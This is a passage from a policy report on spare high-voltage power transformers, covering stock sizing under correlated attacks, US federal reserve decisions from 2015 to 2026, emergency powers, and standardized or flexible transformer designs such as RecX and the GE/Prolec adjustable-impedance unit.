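Four such fleets need 24 spares if each keeps its own, but only 17 if they pool them, because the fleets are unlikely to have unusually many failures at the same time. Pooling saves about $49 million and is more reliable, since the four separate stocks have only a 94 percent chance of all being enough.

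The 98 percent target is a choice. If financing and storage cost 8 percent of the purchase price each year, a spare costs $560,000 a year. The first spare for the fleet of 200 is in use 92 percent of the time and prevents about 48 weeks a year without a transformer, at roughly $12,000 per week. The sixth is in use 4 percent of the time and prevents about two weeks, at more than $250,000 per week. Paying that much may be worthwhile where a transformer is a city's only supply, but probably not where losing it only reduces the safety margin.

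### Losses that come together

The calculation above is misleading if an attacker strikes several substations on one night, because the failures are no longer independent. Suppose an attack that destroys 12 of the 200 transformers happens on average once in 50 years. That adds an average of only 0.24 losses a year to the ordinary rate of one. But because the 12 losses happen together, the owner needs 15 spares to keep the chance of having enough above 98 percent. A planner who only raised the failure rate to match would buy seven spares instead of six.

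Suppose the same attack is expected only once in 200 years. The chance of it happening within any one lead time is about 1.2 percent, so seven spares meet the 98 percent target, although they would be far too few after the attack. An owner can meet a percentage target while ignoring any disaster that is rare enough. Planners should also pick a few specific disasters and count how many sites each would leave without a transformer.

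If utilities pool their spares just to save money, they will have fewer available after an attack on all of them. The four separate fleets have an average of 14 spares available at any time, not counting those already in use, while the pool of 17 has only seven. Pooling all 24 would give up the savings but protect every member better.

Grid Assurance, the company that stores transformers for subscribers, simulates more than 10,000 events to decide how many to hold. In a simulation of this kind, a program draws an event such as an earthquake or an attack, works out which transformers it destroys together, and counts the spares needed. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each size of stock would be enough. The results might look like this invented example:

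| Spares needed after the event | Events out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 2 to 5 | 900 |
| 6 to 15 | 90 |
| 50 | 10 |

Five spares cover 99 percent of the events, and 15 cover 99.9 percent. This model improves on the independent one because it accounts for events that destroy many transformers. But the number of spares needed depends heavily on how many of the largest attacks the modelers include. If they included 20 instead of 10, and 10 fewer small events, 15 spares would cover only 99.8 percent, and a company aiming for 99.9 percent would have to buy 50.

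Nobody has measured how often AI-enabled attacks happen, so even simulating a million events would not show how many spares to hold against one. That number is a judgment about how bad an event the country wants to be ready for.

### Why utilities buy too few

Suppose a spare costs a utility $560,000 a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of preventing a blackout that would cost customers $100 million. The spare is worth $1 million a year to those customers. But the utility itself might lose only $5 million in sales and repairs, so the spare is worth $50,000 a year to its shareholders. The utility will not buy the spare unless customers pay for it.

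Regulators decide whether customers pay for spares. Many apply a rule that utilities may charge customers only for equipment that is "used and useful". The Congressional Research Service's report on distribution transformers explains that a spare in a warehouse may not qualify. If it doesn't, the utility earns no return on the money invested in it. Officials at some larger utilities told GAO that regulators had let them recover the cost of some, but not all, of the spares their strategies called for.

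Regulators have reasons to hesitate before approving spares. A spare with a 1 percent chance of use each year has a 74 percent chance of sitting unused for 30 years, and buying it may then look like a mistake. Residential electricity prices are also rising, averaging 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first eight months of 2026, up from 17.03 a year earlier, according to federal figures quoted by Dunlop. But if a utility has a million customers, one spare would cost each of them only about 56 cents a year.

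If regulators approved every request, however, utilities would have a reason to buy more spares than customers need, because they usually earn a return on approved investments. It makes sense for regulators to ask for a calculation like the one above before approving a purchase, and to accept that a useful spare may never leave its warehouse.

A spare can also benefit people who are not the utility's customers. If a small cooperative owns a transformer that supports a whole region, its members would pay for a spare that mostly protects their neighbors. NIAC recommended in 2024 that FERC support including more critical spares in transmission rates, which would spread the cost over more of the people who benefit.

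Owners can also make spares cheaper by rotating them. An owner of 200 transformers might replace five old ones and one failed one each year. If it holds six spares, it can install the oldest spare each time and store the new delivery, so each transformer waits about a year before it enters service. The owner has in effect bought its next six transformers a year early, which costs much less than buying six that never run. This works only if the planned replacements use the same design as the spares.

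### Federal decisions from 2015 to 2026

The US government has considered owning transformers for more than a decade. In 2015, the Department of Energy recommended developing a reserve of emergency spares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Power Transformers* (2022). A House bill that year, H.R. 2244, would have set up a reserve program. The department also asked for a new transformer research program in a $270 million budget request for its electricity office, nearly double the office's funding the year before (Congressional Research Service, *DOE's Office of Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability (OE)*, 2016).

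In December 2015, Congress passed the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which required the Department of Energy to plan a reserve with enough spares, stored in strategic places, to temporarily replace critical transformers after a disaster. The department's *Strategic Transformer Reserve* report of March 2017 described a reserve of well over 100 transformers at five or more sites, but recommended that the government rely on voluntary industry programs and existing reliability standards instead.

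Grid Assurance (2017), which sells access to spares and stood to benefit, welcomed the decision. The evidence for the decision was mixed. Oak Ridge's analysis had found that spares equaled 116 percent of the transformers in the most crucial substations. But five months before the department's report, ICF had told the department that more research was needed to estimate how well the industry programs reduced different risks.

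Congress asked again in 2021, when the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act required the department to assess an inventory of easily moved spares and report by May 2022. GAO found that the department had still not done the assessment as of July 2023. The Congressional Research Service lists four House bills from 2021 and 2022 that would have authorized money for a federally owned reserve. The House passed one of them, the America COMPETES Act, but Congress did not create the reserve.

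In June 2022, President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government finance and direct production. That August, Congress provided $500 million to carry out the act, but the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that any of it was spent on transformers. Half went to electric heat pumps and half to the Department of Defense, which planned to spend it on minerals for batteries and other purposes.

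Later proposals have mostly concerned information and factories. In July 2025, a House committee urged the department to address the shortage of distribution transformers, according to Transformer Technology's *Congress Focuses on Transformer Supply Chain in FY26 Energy Bill* (2025). On December 11, 2025, the House passed H.R. 3638, which would require regular assessments of the electricity supply chain (BillSponsor's *House Bill 3638*). In the debate the day before, an opponent argued that Congress should first examine the constraints on the department, which would have to write the assessments (Congressional Record, 2025). Congress' *HR 7977* (2026), a House bill on energy costs, also has a section on transformers.

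President Trump revived the Defense Production Act for the grid in 2026. In October, the Department of Energy said it would use the act's funding to expand transmission in Virginia and West Virginia (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). According to Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026), the department turned to this money as an older infrastructure grant ran out. At the end of October, it offered more than $230 million for domestic manufacturing of grid equipment (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026), a sum that would buy about 33 large transformers.

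Successive administrations have therefore preferred to support manufacturers and industry programs. New factories can shorten the wait for every buyer, while 33 spares would protect only sites where they fit. But factories take years to open, and a region attacked next month could use only transformers that already exist.

### Mandates, pools and a federal reserve

The table compares the main ways to add spares or redirect existing ones, using a price of $7 million per transformer. That price excludes storage and transport, and a reserve of the largest units would cost more.

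| Policy | Transformers added | Purchase cost | Time until useful | Effect on a tight market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to hold spares equal to 3 percent of the fleet | Up to 200 | Up to $1.4 billion | 2.5 to 4 years | Adds orders |
| Subscription pool of 100 | Up to 100 | Up to $700 million | 2.5 to 4 years | Adds orders |
| Federal reserve on the 2017 scale | Well over 100 | Well over $700 million | 2.5 to 4 years after funding | Adds orders and may raise prices |
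| Virtual reserve | None until orders slump | None until then | Probably many years | Adds no orders now and encourages expansion |
| Emergency orders | None | Compensation to owners and buyers | Weeks for a stored spare, months for one on order | Makes another buyer wait |

The mandate in the table applies the ratio of six spares per 200 transformers to the whole American fleet and would cost about $4 per American. The number of new spares needed could be lower, because many owners already hold enough, or higher, because fleets of unusual designs need proportionally more.

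Existing rules stop short of such a mandate. Owners can keep spare equipment as one way to meet physical security standards, and GAO notes that some regional grid operators require spares on hand. If a rule only counted transformers, an owner could comply by keeping an old unit that fits none of its important sites. A better rule would require a compatible spare, or a contract for one, for each site whose loss would leave customers without power.

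A subscription pool lets utilities share fewer transformers than they would need separately, but it serves only those that join. Utilities have little reason to subscribe if they expect the government to rescue them. Grid Assurance's narrow membership suggests that a voluntary pool will leave much of the country uncovered.

A federal reserve of transformers could protect utilities that cannot afford spares, including cooperatives with no right to use anyone else's. It would also be available for emergencies that private contracts don't cover. Officials and utilities told GAO that the reserve would be hard to run, because the government would have to keep many types of transformer in several secure warehouses and transport them when needed. One utility paid more than $400,000 to truck a transformer about 275 miles.

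After an attack on several utilities, officials would also have to choose which utilities get the spare transformers. They should settle the rules beforehand, because every owner will have a plausible claim. They could apply the same test they use to order repairs, starting with the site where a transformer would reconnect the most people soonest. Rules based on membership or political influence could send a spare to the wrong place.

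Some smaller utilities suggested a federal stock of mobile substations instead. These could supply some customers while the utility waits for a permanent transformer, and the government could then move them to the next emergency. Others wanted the federal agencies that sell hydroelectric power to store privately owned spares on their land, or the government to compile a national list of spares. These ideas would cost less than a full reserve. A list would help officials decide which transformers to buy, although it would not add any to the supply.

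There is little public information about national transformer reserves in Europe, Britain or Japan. The clearest foreign comparison is in how utilities buy equipment. Manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities had committed to purchases 5 to 10 years ahead, which reserved a large share of factory capacity.

Reserved factory capacity can replace some spares. In the earlier emergency order, an owner with an immediate production slot and the necessary parts received a transformer in 46 weeks. If a utility with 200 transformers could always get replacements that quickly, it would need three spares instead of six, saving about $21 million. American utilities usually know their specific projects only a few years ahead, so a 10-year commitment could leave them paying for transformers of the wrong size. They could avoid some of this risk by reserving factory time and choosing the design later.

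### A guaranteed buyer for factories

In 2024, NIAC recommended a "strategic virtual reserve," in which the government would buy transformers only when domestic factories' orders fell below an agreed level. It would store them until factories were busy again and lead times had grown too long, then sell them. NIAC compares the plan to farm price supports, except that idle factory capacity rather than low prices would trigger the purchases.

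Some manufacturers expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 and suffered badly in the financial crisis that followed, so they are wary of expanding again. The reserve would reduce that risk by guaranteeing a buyer. Peter Ferrell of the electrical manufacturers' association, NEMA, told Utility Dive that it was "an economic tool" to give manufacturers the confidence to invest, not a physical reserve.

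The Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina should eventually build 57 large transformers a year. If the government guaranteed orders for 80 percent of that output and other customers ordered only 30, the government would buy about 16 transformers for $112 million. If other customers ordered 50, it would buy none. The guarantee could encourage a factory to expand at no cost to the government, as long as demand stayed high.

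A virtual reserve would do little for recovery in the next few years, because the government would not buy anything while factories are full. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIAC would have the government buy when lead times became unacceptably long, but under NIAC's own plan the government would sell at that point. Buying then would lengthen the queue.

The plan would release transformers whenever the market became tight, so a reserve filled during a slump might be empty if an attack came during the next boom. The government could prevent this by setting aside a minimum number for emergencies, such as 50, and selling only the rest. It would also need to choose common designs, inspect the stock regularly and store it in several places near railways or ports, as NIAC recommends.

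The government may already have much of the legal power it needs. On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which covers grid infrastructure and equipment. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it lets the Department of Energy offer grants, loans and purchase commitments. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* adds that the determination waives several of the law's usual requirements. Purchase commitments are the central tool of a virtual reserve, so the government may mainly lack the money and a decision to use them for one.

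### Emergency orders

Emergency powers let the government redirect transformers that already exist or that factories are building. The FAST Act allows the Secretary of Energy, after a directive from the president, to order emergency measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. The Department of Energy's *Transforming the Nation's Electricity Sector* (2017) quotes the provision, which lets the secretary act "with or without notice, hearing or report". The wording seems broad enough to let the secretary order one utility to lend another a spare, though the owner might challenge the order.

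In March 2026, an executive order gave the Department of Energy separate, direct authority to allocate contracts for energy needs under Title I of the Defense Production Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The department could presumably use it to move an emergency equipment order ahead of others at an American factory, though not at a foreign one.

Moving a spare transformer between utilities does not increase the total number available. If one utility has a spare and another has lost the only transformer supplying a town, moving the spare helps the town within weeks but leaves the first utility unprotected until a replacement arrives. That is usually a good exchange after a single attack. If officials expect another attack soon, they might reasonably leave some spares where they are.

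Frequent seizures would also weaken the incentive to prepare. A utility may decide not to spend $7 million on a spare if it expects the government to take it in an emergency. The purchase price alone would not fully compensate the owner, who would also lose the spare's protection for the 2.5 years or more it takes to replace it. A fair rule might give the owner the current replacement cost, a fee for the added risk, and priority for the next suitable transformer.

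The government has also used emergency powers to restrict supply. President Trump's August 2026 order lets officials block some foreign grid equipment, and manufacturers want clearer rules for software and digital parts whose origin is hard to establish (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Anyone buying a spare that may sit in storage for 20 years has to consider whether they will still be allowed to install it.

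### Stockpiling during a shortage

Federal officials and utilities warned GAO that a government reserve could make the shortage worse by adding orders and raising prices. The same objection applies to any large purchase of spares in 2026.

How long an order for spares would delay other customers depends on what the buyer orders and how quickly. If Americans buy between 750 and 1,640 large transformers a year and factories cannot expand, an order for 100 more would delay later customers by roughly three to seven weeks. Spreading the order over five years would add only 20 transformers a year, or 1 to 3 percent of annual purchases. The delay could be much longer if all 100 were for the highest voltages.

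As long as a shortage lasts, each transformer in storage still leaves other projects one transformer short, which adds up to 260 transformer-weeks over five years. In the hypothetical region described earlier, an extra spare saved about 118 transformer-weeks after an attack. If such an attack had a 10 percent chance of happening during those five years, the expected saving would be about 12 transformer-weeks.

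On that basis, the spare is worth buying only if a week without a transformer after an attack does at least 22 times as much harm as a week's delay to an ordinary project. That is easy to believe if the spare would reconnect a town and the project is a data center that opens a little later, but much less likely if the spare would only restore a safety margin and the project is a power plant the region needs. Ordinary failures strengthen the case for spares, since a fleet without a spare will probably need one within a year or two.

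The objection is therefore a good argument against buying spares indiscriminately during a shortage, but a weak one against buying a few for sites that have no other supply. Buyers can also limit the harm by ordering gradually and rotating spares into planned projects.

Retired transformers are another source of spares that uses no factory capacity. When a utility replaces a transformer that still works, it can test the old one and keep it instead of scrapping it. The unit may have only a few years of life left, but in an emergency it needs to last only until a new one arrives.

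## Making transformers interchangeable

If one design could serve many substations, owners would need fewer spares, and manufacturers could start building replacements before anyone knew where they would be installed. Engineers have built or designed several such transformers since 2012. Most worked in tests, but few utilities have bought them.

### What can be standardized

Voltage is the easiest property to standardize because a few combinations are already so common. ABB counted these numbers of transformers in the five main voltage pairs:

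| Voltages (kV) | Transformers | Ratings in use (MVA) |
|---|---|---|
| 230 to 115 | 1,303 | 101 to 643 |
| 345 to 138 | 729 | 112 to 826 |
| 230 to 69 | 576 | 102 to 403 |
| 500 to 230 | 309 | 368 to 2,228 |
| 345 to 115 | 226 | 150 to 813 |

Ratings are also fairly easy to standardize, since a larger transformer can replace a smaller one. Three sizes, say 200, 400 and 650 MVA, would cover every 230-to-115 kV site, although an owner who needed 210 MVA would have to pay for 400. Buyers could also agree on a maximum footprint and on bushing positions. Manufacturers already sell cooling equipment in standard modules. Siemens Government Technologies' *Response to Request for Information (RFI)* (2015) suggested windings that crews could reconnect for different line voltages, and tap changers with a wider range, so that one design could serve several voltage pairs.

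Matching impedance is much harder. It depends mainly on the size and spacing of the windings, so the manufacturer fixes it when building the transformer. The best value also differs between sites. A low impedance helps power flow and keeps the voltage steadier, while a high one limits fault currents. ABB found that average impedances ranged from about 8 to 32 percent across the types of transformer it studied.

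When two transformers run in parallel, each takes a share of the load proportional to its rating S divided by its percentage impedance Z:

share of A = (S_A / Z_A) / (S_A / Z_A + S_B / Z_B)

Suppose transformers A and B run in parallel and are both rated at 600 MVA, but A has an impedance of 7 percent and B has 14 percent. A takes two-thirds of the load. It reaches its limit when the pair is carrying 900 MVA, with B only half loaded. If operators tried to use the full 1,200 MVA, A would carry 800 MVA, a third more than its rating.

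A mismatch may matter less to the wider grid. For ABB's study, the University of Tennessee changed the impedance of one transformer at a time in models of the three main US grids, trying values from 10 to 20 percent. The grids stayed stable because the impedance of the lines matters more than any one transformer's. But the team did not study voltage problems, and after an attack operators might have to use many mismatched spares at once.

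Engineers can raise a spare transformer's impedance by connecting a coil in series with it, but they have no comparably simple way to lower it. A standard spare should therefore have fairly low impedance and windings strong enough to survive the larger fault currents that result.

### RecX

ABB built the RecX recovery transformer for the Department of Homeland Security and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). They wanted to replace a failed 345-to-138 kV transformer in about a week, so ABB split RecX into three single-phase units of 200 MVA each. Each unit weighed about 125,000 pounds without oil, light enough for trucks to haul with permits that took hours to get instead of weeks.

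T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013), written by a manager at the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy, describes the test. On the morning of Monday, March 12, 2012, workers in St. Louis took the partly assembled units out of storage and began draining them. The units reached Houston, 900 miles away, on Tuesday afternoon, and CenterPoint's 35 technicians started assembly on Wednesday. The bushings connected without anyone entering the tank, which kept moisture out, and oil processing took less than a quarter of the usual time. The units were carrying load at 6:15 p.m. on Saturday, after 5 days and 10 hours. Conventional methods take two months or more, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*.

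Monitors from Idaho National Laboratory allowed CenterPoint only minimal preparation, which makes the result more convincing. But the crew knew the date and the route, and could use an existing foundation without having to clear away a burnt transformer. The same job would probably take somewhat longer after a real attack.

RecX ran well during its year in service, but never at more than half its capacity. Its impedance was 14 percent, twice that of the three transformers beside it. If all four were rated at 600 MVA, RecX would carry only 300 MVA when the others were fully loaded, limiting the group to 2,100 MVA instead of 2,400. RecX also had no tap changers, so operators had to lock the tap changers on the other three to control currents circulating between the transformers. Its developers judged it a suitable emergency replacement for more than 90 percent of the transformers in its voltage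 class, but the Houston test suggests that it might not be able to run at full load in some of those places.

ABB lists RecX's efficiency as 99 percent and its design life as 5 to 10 years. At half load and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would waste about $1.3 million more in electricity each year than a transformer that is 99.5 percent efficient. That cost is small compared with the benefit of restoring power to a city but large for permanent use, so an owner would also have to buy a permanent transformer. The developers hoped to store units like RecX around the country, but the obvious customer was a federal transformer reserve, which Congress never created.

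### Wattstock

Wattstock, the company that proposed to rent out spares, also used single-phase units to replace a 400 MVA transformer. The replacement took about seven days, close enough to RecX's time to suggest that the Houston result could be repeated. The project then ran out of funding.

Renting out equipment that customers rarely need is a difficult business. Suppose a set of units costs $7 million to buy, which works out to $560,000 a year for financing and storage. If the set can replace any of 20 transformers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year, customers would need it about once a decade. Each rental would then have to bring in $5.6 million to cover the costs. A subscription spreads that cost, but utilities have to agree to pay before anything fails.

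### ABB's modules

ABB designed its modular transformer as a permanent replacement. Each phase consists of three or four modules in separate tanks. Engineers connect the modules' windings in series for a higher voltage or in parallel for more current. Twelve module designs, two for each of six power ratings, would cover transformers of 100 to 600 MVA and 69 to 500 kV. Every module would be light enough for an ordinary heavy truck to carry, and crews could replace a failed module without replacing the rest.

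ABB tested the idea only in calculations, comparing 30 modular versions with conventional transformers. The modular versions weighed three to five times as much, partly because nine small cores need more steel than one large one. Better core steel kept their energy losses less than 25 percent above those of conventional transformers, and ABB thought further changes could reduce the difference to about 15 percent. If a conventional 300 MVA transformer loses 0.4 percent of the power passing through it, a 25 percent increase in losses would cost about $130,000 a year. ABB also assumed that installation would make up about 30 percent of the initial cost, instead of 15 percent.

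The financial case for the modules depended on shorter outages. ABB assumed that a failure would interrupt supply for five days with modules and 24 days with a conventional transformer, at a cost of 53 cents for each kilowatt-hour not supplied. For a 300 MVA transformer at half load, avoiding the extra 19 days would save about $36 million. ABB put the failure rate at "0.5% over the 30 year lifespan". The expected saving over 30 years is about $5.4 million if that means 0.5 percent a year, but only about $180,000 if it means 0.5 percent for the whole period.

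The 24-day figure is far too short for anyone who has to order a new transformer today, so the modules may be more useful than the calculation suggests. But the calculation also errs in the other direction by treating every failure as an outage, when most substations can lose one transformer without any customers losing power. ABB recommended a pilot installation of at least one phase. Needing so much extra core steel would be an even bigger obstacle now than in 2018.

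### The GE and Prolec transformer

GE and the manufacturer Prolec GE built a transformer with an adjustable impedance, which addresses the problem RecX had in Houston. Ndiaye and Betancourt (2022), in *Design, Deployment, and Characterization of the World's First Flexible Large Power*, describe a 100 MVA prototype with a high-voltage side of about 161 kV and a choice of three lower voltages. A separate tap changer alters the impedance while the transformer is running, without changing the voltage ratio. The impedance can be set from 4.3 to 9.3 percent at a load of 60 MVA, equivalent to about 7 to 15.5 percent at the full 100 MVA. Both values in the Houston example fall within that range.

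An electricity cooperative energized the prototype in Columbia, Mississippi, on September 3, 2021, for a six-month field test. The developers expected the prototype to be at most 20 percent larger and heavier than a comparable conventional transformer. Relay settings have to change with the impedance, so the developers also built a relay that updates its own settings. The project cost almost $3 million, which covered research and testing as well as the transformer, so the total is a poor guide to the price of another unit.

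The test was less demanding than the original plan. *Design, Deployment, and Characterization of the World's First Flexible Large Power Transformer* (Ndiaye, 2019) proposed a 230 kV prototype with an impedance range of 4 to 18 percent. The transformer actually built carried at most 41 MVA in its first four months. The test showed that the mechanism works on a real grid, but not how well it holds up under heavy loads or over decades.

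Prolec GE's *Flexible Large Autotransformer* (2024) advertises versions from 80 to 750 MVA and up to 345 kV for use as permanent replacements. The brochure mentions only one installation, the prototype. Most buyers order a transformer for one site, so they would pay for flexibility they might never use. Manufacturers with full order books also have little reason to promote an unfamiliar product.

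In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy selected a related project, in which GE Vernova would design and deploy a single-phase "universal spare". *Energy Department Advances U.S. Electric Grid Resilience and Reliability* (2024) lists it as one of nine transformer projects, with $2.99 million in funding. According to Pereira, the department was still negotiating the awards in April 2026.

### Why solid-state transformers are not yet a substitute

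A solid-state transformer uses electronic switches to convert the grid's current to a much higher frequency, passes it through a small transformer and converts it back. The core can be small because its magnetic field has less time to build up in each cycle. The electronics can also control voltage and power flow, so a solid-state spare might adapt to many sites.

The largest solid-state transformers demonstrated so far are still much smaller than those used in transmission. Patel (2026) reports in *Major Leap for Solid-State Transformers* that North Carolina State University, the New York Power Authority and EPRI ran a megawatt-class unit on a live local distribution line. Matching the capacity of the smallest large power transformer would take about 100 such units. GE Vernova's solid-state project from the 2024 selection is also for one MVA, and a modular design that the U.S. Department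 of Energy (2023) supported in Atlanta aimed for five MVA.

A semiconductor switch can usually withstand only a few thousand volts, so a 345 kV solid-state transformer would need long chains of switches that share the voltage evenly. When a fault draws a large current, the switches also overheat much faster than the tons of copper and oil in a conventional transformer. Direct-current converter stations already use electronics to handle hundreds of megawatts, but each station fills a large site and still needs big conventional transformers.

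### What standardization would save and cost

In the earlier example, a fleet of 200 transformers needed 20 spares if it was divided into ten incompatible groups, but only six if every unit was interchangeable. Holding 14 fewer spares would save about $8 million a year. If building to one design also cut the price of each transformer by 10 percent, the owner would save another $11 million a year across the whole fleet.

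Extra power losses could easily wipe out those savings. If the standard design wasted 0.1% more of the power passing through it than custom designs do, and all 200 units were rated at 300 MVA, the extra losses would cost $26 million a year. A standard for the whole fleet therefore makes financial sense only if it is almost as efficient as a custom design, unless the owner puts a high value on faster recovery. Efficiency matters much less for flexible spares, because they waste no power while in storage.

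Factories would save engineering time, but this alone would not shorten the wait much. Using an existing design saved 12 weeks in the earlier example of a 128-week order. The gain could be larger if a shortage of engineers is limiting output. An analyst quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* says the time needed to train engineers in custom designs holds back expansion. In the same article, the German substation builder Kaufmann Electric reports that one design now fits about 80 percent of its projects. Its projects are mostly new, so it can design the substation around the transformer, which a utility with a damaged 50-year-old yard cannot do.

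Standardization would also make unfinished transformers useful in an emergency. Factories may be building roughly 330 large transformers for American buyers at any time. If a fifth of them shared one design, an owner who needed that design could negotiate for one of about 66, some only weeks from completion. Siemens suggested stockpiling the standard parts that take longest to get, then adding the custom parts after a disaster.

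Crews would also learn one installation procedure and carry one set of tools and fittings. That would help most after a widespread attack, when they might have to work at an unfamiliar utility every two weeks.

The most serious objection to standardizing transformers is that identical equipment can share a flaw. A weak bushing used in 1,000 standard units could force operators to reduce the load on all of them until someone found the cause, whereas one in a custom transformer would affect a single owner. For AI-enabled attacks, the greater danger is a flaw shared by relays or tap-changer controls of the same model. A transformer that changes its impedance and relay settings automatically gives owners more software to protect, although Prolec GE also offers a version that crews must switch off before changing its impedance.

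Owners can avoid much of this risk by standardizing the parts that take years to replace and varying the ones that take weeks. For example, two identical transformers can have relays from different makers. To limit hidden manufacturing flaws, several factories could build to the same voltages, dimensions and impedance with different internal designs.

### Voluntary specifications, joint purchases and mandates

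American efforts to standardize designs have focused on distribution transformers, which come in more than 80,000 configurations. In 2024, utilities and manufacturers met with government support to simplify the specifications. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a plan to sort features into those that must stay, those a utility could change with internal agreement, and those it could drop or exchange. By April 2026, a few volunteer utilities were trying out the results.

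This method could also work for large transformers, and it leaves decisions to engineers who know their own systems. Its weakness is that every utility can keep the exceptions it prefers, and a common specification does little if each buyer changes two items.

A purchasing consortium gives buyers a stronger reason to give up custom features, because it could bargain for lower prices and early production slots in return. If 20 utilities each agreed to take two standard transformers a year, their 40 orders would fill about 70 percent of the planned output of Siemens Energy's North Carolina plant. Some large buyers already sign framework agreements for a target volume instead of ordering project by project, and Hitachi Energy told pv magazine that such contracts help it decide when to expand. Small utilities would benefit most, but they would need the option of ordering one transformer every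 few years.

Siemens preferred central purchasing by the government. Central purchasing would guarantee a common design, but federal and industry officials told GAO that the lack of standardization was an obstacle to a federal reserve. The government could start with the few voltage pairs where one spare would fit many sites.

A mandate would reach owners who ignore voluntary standards, but it could lock in a poor design. It also might not last long enough for a manufacturer that needs three years to build a factory. In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) adopted stricter efficiency standards for distribution transformers. Two years later, the department was considering changes and argued that the rule might threaten national security (Walton, 2026, *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns*). Utility associations had supported the 2024 requirements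 and opposed repealing them.

A mandate would probably work best if it were narrow. Regulators could require new substations to leave enough room for a standard spare and to place the connections where the spare can use them. This costs little if it is done before construction starts. A consortium is better suited to choosing the transformers, because its members would have to use them.

### How long the fleet would take to change

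If transformers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace 2.5 percent of the original fleet each year. The table shows how quickly a standard would spread if every new transformer followed it.

| Years after the first deliveries | Standard share, fleet the same size | Standard share, fleet growing 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percent | 38 percent |
| 20 | 50 percent | 66 percent |
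| 30 | 75 percent | 86 percent |
| 40 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

If only half of buyers followed a voluntary standard, these shares would be half as large. The first deliveries would come two to four years after the first orders.

The fleet's age could speed up the switch to interchangeable transformers. GE (2021) said that more than 70 percent of large American transformers were over 25 years old and about 15 percent were over 40. If owners retired every unit at 40, they would replace more than 70 percent of the 2021 fleet by 2036. But many owners keep transformers longer. ABB estimated that more than a third were already over 50, which conflicts with GE's figures but is even stronger evidence of late retirement. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported in November 2026 that some orders were taking more than three years, which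 gives owners another reason to keep old units running.

For at least the next decade, most sites that lose a transformer will have been built around an old custom design. Spares bought now should therefore fit those sites, not just future substations, even if that requires adjustable impedance and several voltages, and wastes some power.
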